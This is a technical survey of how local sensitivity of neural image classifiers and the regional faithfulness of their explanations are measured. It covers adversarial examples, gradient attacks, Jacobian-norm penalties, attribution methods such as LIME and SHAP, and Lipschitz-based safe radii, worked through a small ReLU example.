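# Measuring the local sensitivity of neural classifiers and the regional faithfulness of their explanations

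## Classifiers, small perturbations and explanations: what the measures have to capture

A neural classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Since about 2013, researchers have studied two weaknesses of these classifiers. The first is that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the assigned class. Studying this requires a measure of local sensitivity, which is how much a classifier's output changes under small changes to a given input. The second is that an explanation of the classifier's answer, such as a map of the pixels that counted most, can be right for the input it was computed for but wrong for nearby inputs. Researchers therefore also need a measure of regional faithfulness, which is how well an explanation made for one input describes the classifier over a region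 around that input.

Both kinds of measure describe the shape of the same function near the same point, so it makes sense to treat them together. Sensitivity depends mostly on how steep the function is, while whether a simple explanation holds over a region depends mostly on how straight it is. A function can be both straight and very steep, so a classifier can be easy to explain and still easy to fool with small perturbations.

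### Scores, margins and gradients

The input x is a list of d numbers. For MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, d = 784. The network turns x into one score for each of K classes, f_1(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The raw scores are often easier to interpret, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores to generate images typical of a class.

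What decides a prediction is a difference of scores. If c is the predicted class and j a rival, the margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

and the prediction changes when the margin reaches zero. With K classes there are K − 1 margins to watch.

The gradient of the margin, ∇g(x), is a list of d slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the margin changes as one input number changes and the rest stay put. Stacking the gradients of all K scores gives a table with K rows and d columns, the Jacobian; subtracting row j from row c gives back the gradient of the margin. For a small change δ to the input,

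g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. A great deal turns on how far from x this approximation stays good.

### The size of a change

A norm measures the size of δ. The l2 norm is straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an l-infinity limit of 8/255, common in tests on images, lets every pixel shift by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.

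Each norm has a partner for measuring slopes, its dual norm. Over all changes δ of size at most 1 in the l_p norm, the largest possible value of w·δ is the l_q norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute values. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, derive from this the distance between a point x and the surface on which a straight margin w·x + b equals zero:

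distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

If the margin is 5 and the slopes are 3 and 4, the decision surface is 5/5 = 1 away in the l2 norm. In the l-infinity norm it is 5/7 ≈ 0.71 away, because both inputs can change by the full amount at once.

This effect is much larger with hundreds of inputs than with two. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if n weights have an average magnitude m, a change of at most ε per input can shift the output by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to n, while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε. At n = 784, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84. The paper argues that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make neural networks fragile, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme non-linearity.

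### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

Many of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, t). A unit is on when it passes a positive number through and off when it replaces a negative one with zero. The layers around it only multiply by fixed weights and add fixed offsets, so as long as no unit switches, the whole network computes f(x) = Vx + a with fixed V and a. This function is affine, though it is usually called linear. Croce and colleagues compute V and a from a single forward pass. The region where they hold is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each hidden unit contributes one flat surface that may form a face. Crossing a face switches a unit, and the slopes in V can change abruptly.

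*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) cites an earlier result that the number of linear regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Within any one region, finding the nearest point at which two classes tie is a problem with a single solution, as *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and the hard part is how the regions fit together. The density of the regions also seems to matter, since *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects it to the total variation of the function, roughly how much the function goes up and down, and through that to robustness.

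### The running example

The running example is a classifier with two classes, A and B, a single input number x, and the margin

g(x) = 1 + x − 6 max(0, x − 0.5).

The example is a small ReLU network with a direct connection from input to output and one hidden unit that switches on at x = 0.5. A positive margin means class A. The input to explain is x = 0, where the margin is 1. The margin rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with slope −5. It is zero at x = −1 and x = 0.8.

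An explanation built from the gradient at x = 0 continues the local slope in both directions, which gives e(x) = 1 + x.

| x | Margin g(x) | Explanation e(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The explanation is exact for x up to 0.5. Beyond that point, its error grows by 6 for every unit of x. Someone who trusted it would conclude that raising x makes class A more secure, but raising x by 0.8 is the smallest change that moves the input out of class A.

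### Adversarial examples and minimum distortion

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier's prediction changes. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which looks for the smallest change r, in the l2 norm, that makes the classifier give an input x + r a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with a standard optimiser that balances the size of r against the network's loss, the training penalty for missing the desired label. They found adversarial examples for every network and every sample they tried. One MNIST network with a test error rate of 1.64% misclassified all its training images when they were adversarially changed by an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel,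 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times larger, made the same network wrong only 5% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input will rarely hit.

The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. In the running example it is 0.8 in all the norms, because the input is a single number. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains how attacks and guarantees bound this minimum. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the minimum can be no larger than the distortion of the adversarial example it finds. A guarantee gives a lower bound, or safe radius, by proving that no change up to that size alters the prediction. A failed attack gives neither bound. Weng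 and colleagues criticise much of the field for using attack results to measure robustness, which confuses the strength of the network with the strength of the attack.

Bounds matter because the exact minimum is usually infeasible to compute; for ReLU networks the general problem is NP-hard. Croce and colleagues use the linear pieces to get a lower bound with little computation. They compare the distance from x to the nearest face of its own region with the distance to the surface where the classes tie under the local linear formula. If the tie is nearer, its distance is the exact minimum. If the face is nearer, its distance is a safe radius, since the formula holds that far and gives no tie. For the running example at x = 0, the face is 0.5 away and the tie is 1 away, so the safe radius is 0.5, well below the exact minimum of 0.8. On normally trained networks the regions are so small that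 the method yields no useful guarantee, so Croce and colleagues also proposed a training penalty that enlarges them.

### Gradient-based attacks and adversarial training

The gradient shows an attacker which way to push each input number. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step,

x + ε sign(∇L),

where L is the loss, high when the network scores the correct class poorly. Every input number moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear classifier this is the most damaging change of its size. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 it drove the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%, and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller length α and after each step moves the result back inside the allowed region if it has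 left it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points and found that the losses it reached were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The running example shows why the starting points matter. At x = 0 the margin decreases to the left, so a gradient attack moves left. With a budget of 0.9 it stops at −0.9, where the margin is still 0.1, and misses an adversarial example at 0.8. A PGD run that starts between 0.5 and 0.9 moves right and succeeds. A uniformly random start lands in that interval 22% of the time, so ten independent starts would all miss it about 8% of the time. With a budget of 1, the leftward attack succeeds at −1 and gives an upper bound of 1 on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, which is actually 0.8.

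Adversarial training uses attacks as a source of training data. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues the aim is to choose the network's weights θ so as to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label and the average runs over the data. The inner problem is an attack and the outer problem is ordinary training on what the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used their one-step attack in this way and cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD inside, Mądry and colleagues reached an accuracy under attack of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

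Figures like these depend on the attack used. The usual test is now AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it combines two automatically tuned versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's inventors applied it to more than 50 defended models, the robustness previously claimed for most of them proved to be over ten percentage points too high. Against AutoAttack, the robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 27% and 64% accuracy at the l-infinity limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the range is 26% to 64% at half that limit. The protection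 also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, to between 50% and 84% for the robust ImageNet models, compared with about 94% for the ordinary reference model.

### Local explanations

A local explanation describes one prediction. Most of the explanations discussed here are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest attribution is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues justified it as the slope of the best linear approximation to a class score near the image, and displayed the sizes of the slopes as a brightness map.

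Gradient maps of images look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes themselves fluctuate. They followed a very short line from one image to another that looked identical and plotted the slopes for a single pixel. The slopes swung widely, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and more than 50 samples added little. The choice of noise level can change the sign of the explanation. In the running example, with the same input and classifier, the average slope at x = 0 is 0.86 for noise with standard deviation 0.25, 0.05 at 0.5, and −0.85 at 1.

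*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It switches parts of the input off at random, such as words in a text or patches of an image, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. Samples closer to the original input count for more, with weight exp(−D²/σ²) at distance D, and the linear model may use only a few features. In one test, a text classifier told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also note the method's main limitation, which is that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

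In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduce SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a model's output among its features, treated as players. The share of feature i is a weighted average of how much the output changes when i is added to each subset S of the other features, with weights |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!, where M is the number of features. Lundberg and Lee prove that only these shares, known as Shapley values, satisfy all three of these conditions: the shares and a baseline add up to the output, a missing feature has a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same. They also show that a LIME-style regression recovers the Shapley values with a particular weighting of the samples. For a linear model with independent features, the share is w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), the slope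 times the feature's difference from its average.

As that average shows, SHAP requires an assumption about what an "absent" feature looks like. With a single feature, the share is the margin at the input minus the margin at the reference. For the running example at x = 0, a reference of 0.5 gives a share of −0.5 and a reference of 1 gives 2. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) find that every method in this family involves such a choice, whether of a reference, a neighbourhood or a rule for absent features, so it is unsurprising that the methods disagree. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

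### Faithful, plausible, worst-case, average

Asking people cannot establish which explanation is right, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Human judges can assess only plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer. The evidence for SmoothGrad largely concerned plausibility, since its inventors had no ground truth to compare with and judged the maps by eye.

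Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, if necessary within particular neighbourhoods of inputs, as regional faithfulness does. A computer can check regional faithfulness by comparing the explanation's numbers with the classifier's, but this tests only whether the outputs agree, and two models can compute the same outputs differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, which researchers approach through proxies that can disagree. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that terms also vary, so that what one work calls "robustness" another calls "stability" or even "fidelity". They use "sensitivity"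 for changes in the explanation, whereas local sensitivity in this report refers to changes in the classifier's output.

Any measure over a region must also either take the worst point or average over all points. The local Lipschitz constant takes the worst point, since it is the steepest rate at which a function changes anywhere in the region. Infidelity is an average, the mean squared gap between the output changes an attribution predicts and the classifier's actual output changes. The worst case and the average can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed images as a control for adversarial training, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, about as often as a network with no such training. Between −0.9 and 0.9, the running example has an average margin of 0.73 and a worst margin of −0.5, and its prediction changes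 on only one eighteenth of the interval. The worst point matters against an attacker, who can choose an input from that eighteenth. The average may be the better guide to whether an explanation will usually hold for similar inputs, provided the inputs that turn up resemble those in the average.

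## The Jacobian norm: sensitivity measured at a single point

The simplest measure of local sensitivity uses only the slopes at the input itself, which make up the Jacobian. Its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, combines them into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. If every input number receives an independent random change with variance ε, the mean squared change in the outputs is about ε‖J‖_F². A large norm therefore means that small random noise changes the classifier's outputs strongly.

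Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used this norm to study generalisation, which is how well a network does on inputs outside its training data. Large networks often generalise better than small ones, although they have more than enough capacity to memorise their training examples. Novak and colleagues asked whether the networks that generalise well compute less sensitive functions. They contrast their "average-case sensitivity" with the highly specific perturbations in work on adversarial examples. They did not test attacks, so linking their measure to attacks requires a separate argument.

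### Measuring steepness and counting bends

Novak and colleagues computed the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, because the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. They averaged its norm over the test images, a calculation that requires no labels.

Novak and colleagues also counted how often the network passes from one linear piece to another. This count roughly measures how much the function bends, whereas the norm measures how steep it is. They took a test image, shifted it sideways step by step until it returned to its starting position, and joined the shifted copies into a closed path. They then sampled the path densely and counted each time a unit switched on or off. In the running example, a path from 0 to 1 and back crosses the bend at 0.5 twice, so the count is 2.

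The study trained 335,671 fully connected networks with random combinations of settings. Widths ran from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers, with five activation functions and five optimisers. Some networks were trained on true labels and others on random ones. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit the data, the main comparisons use only networks that classified all their training images correctly, or nearly all for CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks qualified.

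Among these networks, a larger Jacobian norm correlated with a larger generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy) on every dataset Novak and colleagues tried. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. True labels, randomly shifted and flipped training images, ReLU units and small training batches each reduced both the gap and the norm. The count of bends, however, did not track the benefit of small batches, and it could not be used to compare networks of different sizes, because a network with more units has more switches to count.

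### On and off the training data

The norm also depends heavily on where one measures it. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the norm along ellipses in image space. Along an ellipse through three training images, it dropped sharply near each image and rose in between, where the points are blends of different digits. It rose less between images of the same digit. Along random ellipses, which pass nowhere near real images, it stayed uniform. A norm averaged over random inputs would thus describe the classifier's behavior on inputs it rarely receives, and a norm averaged over real images may miss steep regions nearby.

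The norm is harder to interpret at a single image. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. This happens because the softmax function makes the slope of the correct class's probability p roughly proportional to p(1 − p), as Novak and colleagues show. That product is close to zero whenever the network is very confident, whether it is right or wrong.

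In the running example, the Jacobian norm can be lowered without making the classifier any safer from attack. At x = 0 the margin is 1, the probability of class A is 0.73, and the Jacobian norm of the two probabilities is 0.28. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the probability of class A to 0.99995, which lowers the norm by a factor of more than 400, to 0.0006. The prediction still changes at −1 and 0.8.

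### From slopes to distance

The way around this is to divide the margin by the dual norm of its gradient, so that any rescaling of the scores cancels out. This is the distance formula for a straight margin. For a curved or bent margin, it gives an estimate that assumes the slopes at x hold all the way to the surface. With several classes one takes the nearest rival. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, write the estimate for the l2 norm as

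d* ≈ min over j of (f_c − f_j) / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖₂.

They then connect it to the Jacobian of the raw scores. The squared length of a difference of two gradients is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, and ‖J‖_F² contains both of those squared lengths. Hence

d* ≥ (smallest margin) / (√2 ‖J‖_F).

If the margins stay the same, a smaller Jacobian norm raises this lower limit. But the limit applies only to the estimate d*, so the true distance can be smaller.

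In the running example at x = 0, the margin and its slope are both 1, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 1.0. The true minimum adversarial distortion is 0.8, so the estimate is too high by a quarter. It matches the distance to the left boundary at −1, but the nearer boundary is to the right at 0.8, beyond the bend. The error grows as the input approaches the bend from the left. At x = 0.49, the estimate is 1.49 and the true distance is 0.31. At x = 0.51, just past the bend, the estimate is 0.29, which is correct.

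Another weakness of the Jacobian version is that its limit depends on how the margin is divided between the two scores, even though the division doesn't change how any input is classified. If class A's score is g and class B's is always 0, then ‖J‖_F = 1 and the limit is 0.71. If the scores are g/2 and −g/2, then ‖J‖_F = 0.71 and the limit is 1.0, which is more than the true distance.

### Random noise and worst-case perturbation

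The distance formula describes a step in the worst direction, and the distance in a random direction is much greater. Let w be the gradient of a linear margin and v a random direction of length 1. Only the component of v along w changes the margin, and in d dimensions that component typically has length about 1/√d. A step along v must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case step. For an MNIST image √d is 28, and for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels it is about 388.

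Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this and also treated the intermediate cases, where an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, the distance is √(d/m) times the minimum, up to constants that do not depend on d. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a photograph. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for linear classifiers with random weights, under both Gaussian noise and noise spread uniformly within an ℓ_p ball.

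For non-linear classifiers, the proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires a nearly flat decision surface. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the surface on either side. For a purely random direction, this radius must be at least 5d times the minimum distortion, or about 750,000 times for a 224 × 224 photograph. This condition is severe, and ReLU networks violate it because their decision surfaces have creases. The formula still fitted the four image classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues tested. With 1,000 images per classifier, the measured distance was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance for subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. They illustrated the purely random case only on individual images.

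This explains why Szegedy and colleagues found that networks withstand random noise several times larger than the perturbations that fool them. It also means that surviving random noise is weak evidence of safety, and weaker the more inputs a network has. Although the Frobenius norm reflects average sensitivity, it also bounds the worst case. The steepest rate at which the outputs can change at x is between ‖J‖_F/√K and ‖J‖_F, so with ten classes the norm determines the worst-case slope to within a factor of 3.2. Its main limitation as a guide to attacks is that it describes the slope at only one point.

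Recent work confirms that only a few input directions are dangerous. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven directions, out of 784, to which a network responds most strongly. Removing those seven from adversarial perturbations reduced their effect by about two thirds, while removing seven random ones barely reduced it.

### Training for a smaller norm

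If large slopes bring the decision surface closer, training can penalise them. Jakubovitz and Giryes took trained networks and trained them further with an added penalty on ‖J‖_F. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly uses the linear distance formula to estimate the nearest boundary and steps towards it until the prediction changes. The distances below are the average l2 size of the perturbation divided by the l2 size of the image.

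| Training on MNIST | Norm at original images | Norm at attacked images | DeepFool distance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.207 | 99.08% |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.224 | 99.03% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.342 | 98.44% |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.363 | 98% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the distance from 0.012 to 0.034, and adding adversarial training raised it to 0.060, with little change in accuracy. On MNIST, robustness peaked at the chosen penalty strength, and stronger penalties reduced both robustness and accuracy.

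The penalty reduced the norm on MNIST by a factor of 4.4 but increased the distance by a factor of only 1.7. Under the linear formula, the distance would have grown by a factor closer to 4.4 if the margins had stayed the same, so the margins probably shrank along with the slopes. Adversarial training left the norm unchanged at the original images but lowered it at the attacked ones, so measuring only at the original images would have missed the improvement.

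These results are now mainly of historical interest. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested their penalty only against DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, and an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. On MNIST, it protected against the few-pixel attack less well than a penalty on the gradient of the loss did. All three attacks follow gradients, so the tests could not rule out gradient masking, where gradients become uninformative but adversarial examples still exist.

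Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran a much harder test in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack. During training, they penalised the l1 norm of the loss gradient, computed on unaltered images only. The l1 norm is dual to the l-infinity norm, which bounds the attacks they wanted to resist.

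| l-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered images) | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 51.58% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved more than 90% of the robustness of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. The gap widened as the limit grew, as expected for a method that controls slopes only at the images themselves.

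The penalty's effect also depended on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a standard network with ReLU units and made a copy with GELU units, whose slope changes gradually. The GELU network became about as robust under the penalty as under adversarial training. With ReLU units, accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply and robustness barely rose. They attribute this to the gradients of a ReLU network, which jump from one linear piece to the next. The running example shows that we can infer little about one side of a jump from the slope on the other.

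Both lines of work have continued. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* penalises the network's response along its seven directions, which takes less computation than adversarial training with three PGD steps. Adversarial training with many steps remains substantially better at large perturbation limits. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) avoid writing out the full Jacobian, which is too large for a deep network. They penalise the length of its longest row, which is the steepest gradient of any single output. Their algorithm multiplies the Jacobian and its transpose by random vectors of +1s and −1s, uses the products to estimate which row is longest, and computes that row's length exactly. They report that image classifiers generalise better than with earlier Jacobian penalties,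 and that recommender systems become more resistant to attack.

### Does vulnerability grow with the number of inputs?

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, because many small changes add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The usual initialisation gives weights a typical size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, to keep the signal from growing from layer to layer. If every input moves by ε, the output can then move by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, this is 2.8, compared with 7.84 for a fixed average weight of 0.1.

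Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this √d growth holds for ReLU networks with almost any arrangement of layers, but only before training. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, while the average l1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability grew with it. At a fixed size, networks with larger gradient norms were more vulnerable, and this relation was nearly the same across training methods.

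Daniely and Mehalel (2026) have since strengthened the theory in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proving that a convolutional network with random weights usually has an adversarial example at an l2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, and that a single gradient step finds it. Their proof applies to smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers. It uses three bounds: the output at x is at most some constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a radius of 2a/C. Along a path of length 2a/C that follows the gradient downhill, the slope therefore stays at least 2C/3. The output falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign flips. A measurement at one point doesn't limit how much the gradient changes nearby. In the running example, the slope goes from 1 to −5 within a distance of 0.5.

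There are good reasons not to conclude from these results that high-dimensional inputs always make classifiers fragile. Both proofs concern untrained networks. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images contained no new information, and when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained with PGD, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared. On photographs originally at least 256 × 256 pixels in size, PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at 256 × 256 than on shrunken versions. Models with the same number of inputs can also differ greatly in sensitivity. Among the ImageNet models that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared, an ordinary Swin Transformer had an average gradient norm of 3,892, while an adversarially trained one with the same architecture had 37.

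In the best recent test, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs of seeds and food, as well as AI-generated pictures, to several sizes between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images. Attacks consistently became easier as resolution rose, with and without defences. For one network on the seed images, the necessary change fell from 1.74 to 0.17 millionths, a factor of ten. The √d rule would predict a factor of 39, the ratio of the pixel counts, but this network resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it, so it is not a clean test of the rule.

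Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the data are the cause. According to several theorems, adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class spreads out smoothly over the space of possible inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had objected that image classes do not spread out this way, and the new measurements support this objection. The volume that a class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as the input dimension grows, so the theorems do not guarantee adversarial examples for such images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend they found comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

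Other papers study dimensions other than the number of inputs. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) varies the number of directions the attacker can use while keeping the number of inputs fixed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the dimension of the set of inputs that a model assigns to a class. Among robust ImageNet models, those with a lower dimension tended to have higher accuracy under attack. This correlation is limited evidence because it comes from a few published models. However, unlike the number of inputs, this dimension is a property of the trained model, so it can explain differences between classifiers that have the same number of inputs.

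### Gradient norms as a diagnostic today

Researchers still routinely use gradient and Jacobian norms to explain why a model is or is not robust. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) bounds the squared output change under a perturbation of size ε by ε²‖J‖₂² plus a remainder of order ε³, where ‖J‖₂ is the largest rate of change in any direction. The remainder accounts for changes in the slopes, so the bound is informative only for very small ε. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the Frobenius norm to language models. It takes slopes with respect to the model's internal state because text input cannot change by tiny amounts.

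Gradient norms can mislead when they are computed from the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average norm fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, so measuring it on training data makes a network look safer than it is. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which uses average gradient norms to select training examples, reports that adversarial training raises them. However, the robust ImageNet models of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had much smaller norms than ordinary models. The loss gradient nearly vanishes on any example that a network classifies correctly and very confidently, so comparisons between networks may depend on how closely each one fits its data. A near-zero gradient can also hide vulnerability completely. In the comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a ten-step PGD attack on an ordinary ImageNet network failed on 0.25%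 of the images. The average gradient norm was 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the others, yet AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) therefore combines the average norm with measurements at points other than the original input: how much the gradient varies under small random noise, how much its direction varies, and how its length changes between steps of an attack. Together they can distinguish a network whose gradients are small from one whose gradients keep changing direction, which makes it hard for an attacker to find a stable path even where the gradients are large.

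## The CLEVER score and the gradient-masking objection

The slope can change on the way to the decision surface, so a guaranteed distance requires the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the surrounding region. This constant is very hard to compute for a deep network, so in 2018 Weng and colleagues introduced the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates it from random samples. Critics soon objected that the estimate can be badly wrong without warning.

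### A safe radius from the steepest slope

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the guarantee on which CLEVER rests. Let g be the margin over one rival class and δ a change of size at most R. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the margin changes by the accumulated slope:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt.

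By the definition of the dual norm, ∇g·δ is never lower than −‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. If L is the largest value of ‖∇g‖_q within distance R of x, then

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖_p.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is below g(x)/L. The safe radius is therefore

min( g(x)/L, R ).

The safe radius is capped at R because L bounds the slopes only within that distance. If there are several rival classes, the smallest of their safe radii applies. No attack within this radius can change the predicted class, and when the margin is linear, the radius equals the distance to the decision surface.

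Hein and Andriushchenko call L the local cross-Lipschitz constant because it applies to the difference between two scores. Bounding each score separately and adding the bounds would give a larger constant, since two scores can both rise steeply while their difference hardly changes. Using the difference also avoids a weakness of the Jacobian norm, whose limit depends on how the margin is divided between the scores.

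Using a local constant also matters. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant would reflect only the sharp transitions, even for inputs far from them. Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global constants on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The safe radius from the global constant averaged between 21% and 69% of the radius from the local constant on MNIST, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10.

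In the running example at x = 0, where the margin is 1, the result depends strongly on R:

| R | Steepest slope within R | Margin divided by slope | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

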